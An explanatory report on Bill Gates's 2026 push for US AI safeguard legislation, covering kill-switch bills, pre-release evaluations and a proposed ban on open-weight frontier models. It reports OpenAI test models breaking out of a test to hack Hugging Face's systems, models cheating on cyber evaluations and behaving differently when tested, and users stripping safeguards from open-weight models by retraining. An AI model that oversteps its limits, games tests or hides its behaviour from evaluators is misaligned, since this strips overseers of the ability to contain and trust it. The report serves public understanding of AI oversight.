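# Bill Gates's September 2026 call for US legislation on AI safeguards

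## What was the state of the argument over AI rules when Bill Gates spoke?

On 27 September 2026, NBC's "Meet the Press" broadcast a taped interview in which Bill Gates called on the US Congress to pass a law requiring safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). His reasons were that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough" and that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry (Reuters, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026).

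Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and left its board in 2020. He still chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity with assets of $89 billion according to Știrile ProTV's *Bill Gates avertizează asupra riscurilor IA*. Microsoft now builds its own AI models, so the kind of law he wants could apply to it. By the time he spoke, the heads of the largest AI companies had said publicly that development was going too fast, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked Washington for a way to slow it, and President Trump had dismissed calls for new AI laws as a "hoax".

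### The July incident and the vocabulary of the debate

The events leading up to the interview began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026). That episode illustrates most of the terms that recur in the debate.

One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was then a **frontier model**, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. A chess program is not a frontier model, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A company that makes a frontier model is called a frontier developer, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are the two that come up most often. A model loses the label when newer ones surpass it, which can happen within a year.

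OpenAI was running a **safety evaluation**, a test of whether a model can do dangerous things or acts against its instructions. Developers usually run such tests before they release a model. This one measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks.

A **safeguard** is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as helping with a cyberattack. They can put other safeguards around the model, such as the classifiers in OpenAI's public products, which are separate programs that look for high-risk hacking activity and block it. A safeguard can also be a duty on the developer, such as letting outside inspectors in. For the July test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left the classifiers off to find out the most the models could do.

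TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese AI model running on machines under its own control. This is possible with an **open-weight model**, one whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) anyone can download. Users can run such a model without asking its maker, which was useful to Hugging Face in an emergency. They can also alter it and remove its safeguards, and the maker cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

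**Self-regulation** means that companies write and enforce their own rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. One form of it is a voluntary commitment, a public promise to take a safety measure that no law requires. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Most industries don't voluntarily accept inspection this intrusive, but either company can narrow or drop its commitment.

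The response to the July incident also relied on self-regulation. Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself), and a week later OpenAI identified the agent as its own. OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The company brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, and it promised a technical report. OpenAI was more open than companies in trouble often are, but the early public account came almost entirely from the two companies involved.

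How alarming the incident was depends partly on whose description one accepts. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the phrase that caught on, "went rogue". OpenAI more narrowly said that the models had fixated on getting a good result in the test and gone to extreme lengths to get it. The difference may not matter much to a lawmaker, because on either description a leading developer failed to contain its own models during a test of how dangerous they were. The most capable model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applies only when a model reaches the public would not have covered it.

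### Ten weeks of warnings

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent the government a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the United States to have the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* later put the number of signatures at nearly 1,400. At the end of August, Gates published a long essay on the dangers of AI. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI systems' abilities were growing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

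Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any of this. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left on Tuesday 8 September and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* put the audience for the posts in the tens of millions.

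Coxon's line about extinction spread most widely, but his complaint about incentives bears more directly on legislation. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but it made no difference to the outcome because the company believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that it therefore had to reach superintelligence first. If every developer reasons this way, they will all race even if they are sincere about the danger. Coxon expects superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, to arrive through systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise. He doubted that the industry was on track to stop the race and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

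*Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported that several of the employee's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. (Scripps News misreported the figure as under 10%; IBTimes quotes the post as ">10%".) He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

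News reports tended to treat the two statements as equivalent, but they differ. Coxon gave a date but no probability and was describing what other people believe, while Hubinger gave a probability for a period that runs to 2036. Neither offered a calculation. Hubinger's number is one expert's judgement about a kind of system that does not exist yet, and there are no past cases to check it against. Both men said that present models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps do a great deal of damage to infrastructure. The statements carry weight because of who made them. Hubinger runs the relevant research at a leading developer, and his statement that the central technical problem has no solution so far is unlikely to help the company sell its products.

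Then, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of the companies spoke. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay. An hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, quoted it with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed on Sunday. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" in a post that also argued for spreading AI's benefits widely and letting both closed and open-source models thrive.

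One essay drew four separate reactions of very different strength, though people often speak of them together as a joint call, and Reuters described them as a rare show of unity. Musk's reaction was three words long, Altman made a specific commitment on outside evaluators, and Hassabis endorsed a general direction. The five had signed no common text, so there was nothing precise to hold them to as a group.

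*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) restates the strategy that Anthropic had followed since its founding, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". If one company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, rivals will start to compete on safety. This is about as good a case for self-regulation as the industry has made. But Amodei now thought that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that prevention could keep up. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* summarises his two reasons: AI was becoming able to improve itself, and the Hugging Face incident had happened.

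Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He wrote that progress would still seem fast. He also wanted governments involved, and the other company heads had their own views on what a law should contain.

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump official and an influential voice in Silicon Valley, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole effort was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which established companies get rules written to suit themselves and keep out competitors.

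The challenge is fair, and the companies did have a financial stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, though Altman said OpenAI would delay its offering beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz raised a related suspicion that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

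Antitrust law makes it harder to do as Sacks asked. A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken by its rivals. If several agree to slow down together, they are competitors agreeing to hold back their products, which is the sort of arrangement antitrust law exists to prevent. The Business Times noted that nobody knew whether enforcers would allow it. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before dealing with safety. But it is hard to bind the whole industry to a slowdown with promises alone, which is a large part of why the discussion kept returning to Congress.

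### An absent Congress

When Gates spoke, no federal statute set safety duties specifically for frontier AI developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or keeping particular safeguards in place. General laws, such as those on fraud and computer crime, still applied to them. Scripps News described the companies as more or less responsible for policing themselves and Congress as unwilling so far to rein them in. It also said the White House was moving towards a voluntary framework for reviewing certain models before launch. Some states had passed their own laws, which the Trump administration was working to undermine.

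Coxon's posts had changed the mood among legislators but had not yet changed the law. Within days of his resignation, members of Congress were calling for new rules, and some were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. He did not, and the House had gone home until mid-November, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026), with congressional elections due on 3 November.

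Gates was asking for a law about seven weeks before the House was due back in November. The outgoing Congress would then have only a few weeks left before a new one took over in January 2027. Any bill would also need either the signature of President Trump, who had called the idea a hoax, or enough votes to override his veto. Some of the lobbying had therefore moved to the White House. On the day the interview aired, Reuters relayed a report that Amodei would have dinner there with Trump that evening.

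## What did Gates say, and how far had his view moved?

Kristen Welker, the host of "Meet the Press", asked Gates whether Washington had to legislate on AI, and he answered "Absolutely". He said that "law enforcement and the politicians" needed to join the discussion about what safeguards and monitoring look like, and that this "has to be a required thing". On a literal reading, he was giving law enforcement a part in designing the rules. He did not say who should enforce them, although an unenforced requirement would be hard to distinguish from the self-regulation he was arguing against.

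Law enforcement is relevant because Gates was mainly worried about misuse. "The thing that's urgent has to do with bad people using AI," he said, as opposed to "the AI going off on its own". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), which carries Politico's account of the interview, gives his two examples as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In the September warnings that had alarmed Congress, Coxon and Hubinger, the former and current Anthropic researchers, were mostly describing AI that nobody controls. The two fears call for different laws. A legislator who sees the model as the main danger will think first about testing and containing it before release, while preventing misuse requires somebody to watch what people do with the model afterwards, which is closer to what Gates asked for. He wanted rules in advance because of the possible scale of the harm. Kornick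 (2026), in *Bill Gates warns artificial intelligence 'powerful enough' to cause 'a billion deaths'*, reported that he called it irresponsible not to require more safeguards.

Accounts differ on who would do the monitoring Gates wants. Rai (2026), in *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'*, describes a call for "government monitoring". In Politico's version, companies monitor their own sophisticated models and keep records of "exactly what's being done". Politico's version fits better with his remark that the United States "ought to make sure this is done", which sounds like a government checking on companies rather than doing the monitoring itself. Gates doesn't ask for *continuous* monitoring in either account, but it is a fair inference that he wants it, since a company could hardly record exactly what people do with a model by checking only occasionally.

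Rai says the records are meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before it becomes a crisis. Part of this already happens voluntarily, for example through the classifiers on OpenAI's public products, and a law could require it. But a developer cannot keep records of an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's computer. This is a serious gap in a plan aimed at malicious users, because they have the most reason to choose an unmonitored model.

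In Rai's account, Gates said the rules would add some cost and operational overhead for the industry without dramatically slowing development, which leaves room for some slowing. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards* (2026) reported that he also rejected the argument that China would go without safeguards, telling Welker "I totally disagree with that". He was less hopeful about a formal international agreement. He compared the difficulty of reaching one to that of the Cold War talks on nuclear weapons, with the added complication that private companies are driving the development of AI.

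Gates answered Trump directly: "It's not a hoax at all." But the two men were talking about somewhat different things. Trump had applied the word to AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, and then to all the other bad things, in a post relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*. Gates does not regard a takeover as the urgent problem either. His case for legislation rests on criminals and terrorists using existing tools, so it would hold even if Trump were right about runaway AI. That may be a better argument to bring to this president than Coxon's. Gates has said he wants to meet Trump, and he told NBC he hoped his life's work in the field would add to what the president was hearing from others.

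### The kill switch

Welker also raised the proposal that had gone furthest in Congress, a **kill switch**, which would give federal authorities the legal power and technical means to halt an AI model. Politicians of both parties had proposed versions. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* traces the first to late July, when the AI Kill Switch Act appeared with the backing of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree. The act would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

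On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to speed his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy feared that a model able to improve itself might escape human control. Paul thought Congress did not yet understand the technology well enough for such a broad mandate, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, three days before the Gates interview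 aired.

Kennedy's bill would provide for a technical kill switch but leave the companies to decide when to use it. Federal authorities would gain no power to halt anything. A company that had trained a dangerous model would judge for itself whether the emergency was real, even if it stood to lose a great deal of money by turning the model off.

Gates said he did not oppose a kill switch, but he called it "kind of a weird thing" and said it was not enough. He added that the public discussion of it "just sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". He had two reasons, one much better than the other.

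The better one follows from his worry about malicious users. Records are more useful than a switch against them, because a model that helps somebody design a pathogen may be working exactly as it does for a legitimate biologist. It doesn't look out of control, so nobody has reason to use the switch unless they are already watching what the user is doing. Shutting the model down would also cut off everyone else who relies on it, when the sensible response might be to close one account and call the police.

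His other reason was that AI systems have not yet reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers" and "can't be shut down". This is harder to reconcile with what happened in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems by themselves. That is at least a limited case of grabbing computers. Gates can still say that nobody has met a model that can't be turned off, and he did join the two conditions with an "and". But in August he had treated AI's escape from its creators' control as an alarming milestone and complained that the industry had carried on regardless. It is odd that a month later he treated concern about it as a sign of technical ignorance.

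He does count loss of control among the dangers. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), an interview broadcast on 15 September, he listed it alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity, jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots, and said all of them needed attention. So his remark to Welker is best read as a ranking by urgency. On that reading, the July incident still weakens his position a little. It also supports his argument for records, because a kill switch is of little use until somebody knows which model to switch off, and a week passed between Hugging Face's report of an intrusion and OpenAI's statement that the agent was its own.

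Others in the industry had more practical doubts. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most AI laboratories can already shut their systems down, though lawmakers might need to make that ability compulsory. If he is right, a mandate would mainly guarantee something the leading developers can already do on their own servers, and would do much less elsewhere. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now sits on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worried about businesses whose work would stop overnight if a model became unavailable. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, took a position close to Gates's, saying that a switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set a minimum for emergencies.

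### What he left open

Gates told Welker what kind of safeguards he wanted but said very little about how a law would provide them. He did not endorse any of the several bills available, and he did not name an agency, threshold or penalty.

Without a threshold, it is unclear which models are "sophisticated" enough to need monitoring, and the rule could cover three companies or three hundred. If the law set no penalty, "required" could mean anything from a fine too small to matter to a large developer to an order to withdraw a product. It is also unclear whether the duty would begin at public release or also cover internal tests like the one that went wrong in July. A record of exactly what people do with a chatbot would include many conversations about illness, marriage and money, so somebody would have to decide how long companies keep it and who may read it.

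The choice of agency is awkward for Gates because he does not think the government knows enough about AI yet. When NPR's Scott Detrow put to him Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart, high-IQ president", Gates replied, "I wish it was that simple." He pointed out that the government had plenty of people who understood rockets and nuclear weapons because both came out of government research. AI did not, so federal officials were "playing catch-up" and had to deepen their expertise in biosecurity and cybersecurity. This diagnosis is sound, and it explains why Washington has left so much to the companies. It also means that a regulator created next year would at first depend on those companies for much of what it knew.

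It would be unfair to expect Gates to draft a statute in a television interview. He has also made his case to lawmakers in writing, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which urges them to make AI their top priority.

### From 2023 to August 2026

The demand for compulsory rules was about a month old when NBC broadcast it. Three years earlier Gates had sounded quite different.

In July 2023 Gates published an essay on the risks of AI that took a position between the grim and the rosy, as Pringle (2023) reported in Fortune. It ended by advising the public to engage, because "a healthy public debate will depend on everyone being knowledgeable about the technology". He also wrote that year that AI excited him as much as the arrival of the personal computer and the internet had. He took the risks seriously but wrote about them as problems that a well-informed society could work through,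 partly with the help of AI.

By January 2026 Gates sounded somewhat more worried. In his annual letter, which Pringle (2026) covered, he warned that bad actors could use AI for bioterrorism, the same threat he stressed to Welker in September. He urged people to use 2026 to prepare for the changes AI would bring. He was relaxed about the choice of policies and expected that different political parties would "likely suggest different approaches". He was therefore warning about misuse more than seven months before he insisted on a law.

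Gates broke with his earlier view on 26 August in a 5,784-word essay on his website. *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) called for a plan "to ensure that the good outweighs the bad", which he believed did not exist. Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI* reported that he expected the coming transition to be among the most turbulent times in human history even if things went well, and that he saw no evidence that leaders were confronting it adequately. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) noted that such a warning was unusual from one of technology's leading optimists.

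The essay also said that AI companies should not "lead the charge" in planning the transition, which Gates thought should be the work of "a public democratic process". Gizmodo quotes his list of the people who should take part, which runs from elected officials to health workers and community leaders. The passage concerns the whole social upheaval, including jobs and schools, so it is hard to read as a proposal about safety evaluations. He was more specific about safety. TechSpot reported his view that the newest systems had become too advanced for companies to rely on voluntary commitments and broad principles. He wanted enforceable rules, and tighter testing of any system that could help a bioterrorist. He also thought that each country would have its own bodies to deal with AI, and that a global one would be needed as well because some of the risks cross borders, according to the Washington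 Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*.

The programme covered much more than the safeguards he later discussed with Welker. He proposed a "token tax" on the use of AI, named after the small units of text or data that a model processes. The tax would make it more expensive to replace workers with AI and would raise money for those who lost their jobs. He also wanted society to reserve some jobs for people, such as caring for others. A legislator could agree with all his views on monitoring without supporting either idea.

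Gates was blunter in an hour-long interview with The New York Times the week before the essay appeared. The resulting article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He was dumbfounded that the White House and industry leaders were working on voluntary measures. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!" He added that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems that people could use to make new molecules and unleash a pandemic.

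That is a more definite request than anything in the NBC interview, because it specifies which models a law should cover, based on what they can do, and what should happen to them. A review is also a different safeguard from the records he described in September. It examines a model, ideally before anybody can misuse it, while the records would show what people do with the model later. He seems to want both, and they would work better together, since a review can miss an ability that only appears in use.

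Gates gave the Times two reasons for speaking out when he did. One was that recent progress had far exceeded his expectations. He said only three advances in his life had really astonished him. The first, in 1980, was the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that made personal computers easy to use. The second was an early version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's leaders showed him at his home in 2022, and the third, in 2026, was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he now considered these tools "in a meaningful sense better than I am". His view is some evidence of their coding ability, because few people have followed software development so closely for so long. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, the danger his proposals mostly address.

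The other reason bears more directly on self-regulation. Gates said the industry had once named milestones that would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for bioweapons, but that AI had now reached them and the companies had ignored this. "They're just full speed ahead and hoping that the good outweighs the bad," he said. Fast progress alone might justify only stricter promises, but if companies pass their own milestones without slowing down, there is much less point in asking them for new promises. Gates avoided criticising companies by name, and whether his general charge is true depends on what each developer promised and then did.

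Gates blamed incentives more than character. He said that the people who understand the technology are very worried in private, but tell each other to keep quiet because of "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He thought that companies were responding normally to the market, and that what the market rewarded might conflict with what was best for society. Two weeks later Coxon, who worked at one of the laboratories, said something similar about the race between them.

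Gates conceded to the Times that he might be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive. In 2000 a federal court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was running it. He still supports the technology. On the day of the NPR interview his foundation announced more than $1 billion to widen access to AI tools, and he spoke warmly of farmers in Asia and Africa who photograph a sick crop and use an AI system to diagnose it. He described his aim as "minimizing the bad, while we accelerate the very positive things".

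## What would the law he wants require?

Gates supplied much of the detail of his September request on 4 December, in an open letter to the members and members-elect of the 120th Congress, which convenes in January 2027. The letter proposes seven steps for the first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*, described it as a rare call for specific domestic legislation from Gates, whose political work has mostly concerned subjects such as global health.

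Gates tells lawmakers that the usual comparison between AI and the personal computer or the internet is "totally misleading", because AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks. He made a similar comparison himself in 2023. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he also writes that the problems would be a lot easier to prevent if the technology were advancing more slowly, but none of his proposed steps would limit how fast it advances.

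Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, gives the seven steps in his order:

1. Members of Congress and their staff use AI in their own work.
2. Agencies try out AI in public services and keep human help available.
3. One office in the executive branch directs AI policy across the government.
4. The government tracks changes in the job market, pays for retraining and changes tax rules to favour employment.
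5. Developers share safety evaluations of their most advanced models before release and report incidents, and regulators gain powers over them.
6. Federal standards protect children who use AI companions.
7. The country strengthens its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats and builds an AI-based early warning system.

Much of the letter is about jobs and public services. Gates expects many jobs to disappear, "some permanently", and argues that only the federal government can respond on the necessary scale, as it did in the Great Depression (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). He wants tax law to encourage companies to employ people rather than automate, and he would reserve some work, including teaching, for humans. His ideas for public services include helping families find the benefits they are entitled to, according to Uno TV's *Bill Gates propone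 7 medidas para regular la inteligencia artificial*.

### Safety evaluations before release

Step 5 contains most of what Gates had asked for on television. According to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026), it would require developers of advanced models to give the government their safety evaluations for biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control before release. Gates had told Welker that loss of control was less urgent than misuse, but Step 5 gives it equal standing. The reported demands do not include records of what people do with a model, which he stressed in September.

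Suppose an American developer finishes training a frontier model called Heron in March 2027. The developer's staff test whether Heron can help someone without specialist training make a pathogen, and whether it can break into a copy of a company network unaided. They also check whether it hides what it is doing or tries to get around monitoring. Then they send the results to a federal office and prepare to release the model.

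Congress would have to decide which models this duty covers. It could set a threshold by the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance and an inspector can check. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less of it. A threshold based on what a model can do would measure danger more directly, but nobody can know whether a model has crossed it without testing it. A sensible statute might use computing power to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide who faces stricter rules.

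OpenAI argues that safety requirements should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. That limit works for Heron, but less well for the biological threat that worries Gates most, because a small model trained only on biological data could be dangerous without being a frontier model. In testimony to a House hearing, Pannu (2025) recommended giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, authority to define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society. Gates seemed to have such systems in mind in August, when he called for mandatory reviews of AI that people could use to make new molecules. A law limited to the "most advanced" models might not cover some of these systems.

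It also matters who judges the evaluation. If Heron's developer chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, the government receives a report from a company with a financial interest in the outcome. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders in a September letter that audits must be both mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). The heads of several large developers had already accepted internal and external auditors that month in a voluntary accord with Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In his letter, Gates proposes that a government body develop independent standards for evaluating models, which would at least stop each company from judging itself by its own standards.

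Even an honest and independent test can mislead. Notebookcheck reported in the summer that every model the UK AI Security Institute had tested for cyber abilities cheated at least some of the time, and that models appear to notice when they are being evaluated. If Heron behaves better under test than in use, a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. That is a reason to repeat tests after release and to study how a model reached its answers. Testing is still worthwhile because a bad result is informative.

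### Disclosure or approval

Under a **duty to disclose**, a company must hand over specified information but may then release its model whatever the information shows. It breaks the law if it withholds the information or lies. Under a **duty to obtain approval**, the company may not release the model until an authority agrees, so a slow decision prevents release just as a refusal does. Congress could also choose a middle option, in which a company gives notice, waits for a fixed period, and may then release the model unless the authority objects.

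Gates's letter asks for disclosure. According to Stan's headline, Gates wants Congress to "vet" models, but the table in the same article lists evaluations "shared before release", and Fried and ANI also write of sharing. None of the three mentions a licence. However, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *比爾蓋茲憂AI發展過快 致信美國國會提出百日7大行動* (2026) that Gates also wants regulators to be able to review models and enforce restrictions. Depending on how Congress wrote those powers, they could turn disclosure into something close to approval.

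Suppose the tests show that Heron, with its refusals switched off, gives a novice serious help with a pathogen. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to persuade the authority that its safeguards were good enough. Under pure disclosure, it could report the result and release Heron the next day. Under the letter's rules, the answer depends on what "restrictions" means. The only restriction the reports spell out concerns models whose safeguards users can remove, so it wouldn't stop the release of Heron if the model stayed on the developer's own servers. Gates complained in an August CNN interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, that the criteria for reviewing models and the actions to minimise harm were "really completely missing". His letter would have a new body set the criteria, but it largely leaves Congress to decide what happens after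 a bad result.

There are decent reasons to require only disclosure. David Sacks, the former Trump official, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of training spending. This addresses the suspicion that licensing would protect the largest companies, but does little to prevent delays. An approval office with too few experts could hold up a useful model for months, a problem that disclosure avoids.

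Disclosure can also prepare the way for stricter rules. Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws because they give policymakers the evidence to write binding ones later, while over-prescriptive laws may be "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this gradual approach looks dangerously naive on Amodei's own timetable, which put powerful AI only one or two years away. The objection applies to Gates too. He scorns self-regulation, yet if the law only required disclosure, companies would still decide for themselves whether a dangerous model was safe enough to sell. Requiring them to tell the truth about it would be an improvement, but probably a smaller one than his language calls for.

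A waiting period with a power to object would fit his argument better. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted such a power. Its effect would depend heavily on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized another framework under which CAISI had to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, Heron's developer could wait for the deadline to pass and release it without a completed evaluation.

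Any rule tied to release would also have a gap, because it wouldn't cover a model's earlier use inside the company. Heron's developer will probably use the model to write code and run experiments as soon as training ends. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten, who pointed out that Anthropic had been using its model Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress that the July break-in at Hugging Face showed the danger of letting companies run consequential tests without enforceable standards for containment and oversight. Congress could close much of this gap by starting the duty when staff first use a model widely, or before the riskiest tests, but a developer would then have to report on a model it understood less well.

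### The ban on removable safeguards

The letter's strictest demand is a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. No evaluation would exempt developers from the ban, however reassuring its results about the model's ordinary behaviour.

If Heron's developer offers it only through a website or a paid connection to its servers, the parameters never leave the company. The developer can run classifiers around the model, close abusive accounts and fix weaknesses once someone finds them. If it publishes the parameters, users can run Heron without the classifiers and retrain it on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but they have not yet succeeded reliably. Above the threshold, the law would therefore in practice ban open-weight models.

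The law would need careful wording for borderline cases. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even though nobody downloads it. A developer might also leave dangerous material out of Heron's training, so that the model could help less with dangerous tasks even after a user removed its refusals. Congress would have to decide whether that makes an open release acceptable, given that a skilled user might teach the model the missing material. A test of how dangerous Heron becomes after a determined effort to remove its safeguards would be more useful for these cases than a list of forbidden release methods.

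Supporters of open weights have a serious objection to the idea. In an open letter that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders can breach or misuse them and may be unable to see when they fail. They also argue that concentrating the most capable AI in a few companies creates single points of failure, and that a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and improve it. OpenAI, which sells closed models, has warned that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and adds that open models are useful in cybersecurity and for customers who need to keep data on their own machines. Hugging Face's defence in July was a good example of their use in cybersecurity.

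Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the opposite view. In a heading in *AI #179 Part 2*, he writes that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and "Nothing Can Fix This". The best argument for the ban is that publication is irreversible. When researchers find a dangerous weakness in an open model, the company can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to do harm can keep the old one. The case for open inspection is strong for most software and models, but weak for a model that can help make a pathogen. The complaint about concentrated power is harder to answer. Supervised access for outside researchers would help with inspection, but a few companies would still own the most powerful models.

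The ban's drawbacks depend on the threshold. OpenAI says most open models compete on price, control and speed and are not at the frontier. With a high threshold, hospitals and small companies could keep downloading the models they use now, and the ban would apply only to a future Heron. A low threshold would take away useful tools and add little safety, because equivalent models are already on thousands of computers.

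Many of those models are foreign, like the Chinese one that Hugging Face used, and this limits what Congress can achieve alone. An American statute could stop an American developer from publishing Heron, and perhaps stop American websites from hosting a foreign equivalent. It could not recall existing copies or prevent a laboratory in China from posting new ones on a server there. If a foreign open-weight model can already do what Heron does, keeping Heron closed does not hinder a terrorist. If Heron is well ahead, the ban keeps its abilities from becoming available to anyone who wants them until a foreign developer catches up and publishes an equivalent.

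That delay could still help if governments used it. Gates wants a clearer framework for international cooperation before Trump hosts the G7 summit of large industrial democracies in 2027. 自由時報 reports that he wants the framework to include work with China on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The defences in step 7 would also help, regardless of which country a model came from. They include an early warning system for attacks and, according to The News International, incentives to replace vulnerable code written by people with secure code written by AI. Without some of these measures, the ban would mostly restrict developers that American regulators can already reach.

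### Enforcement and incident reporting

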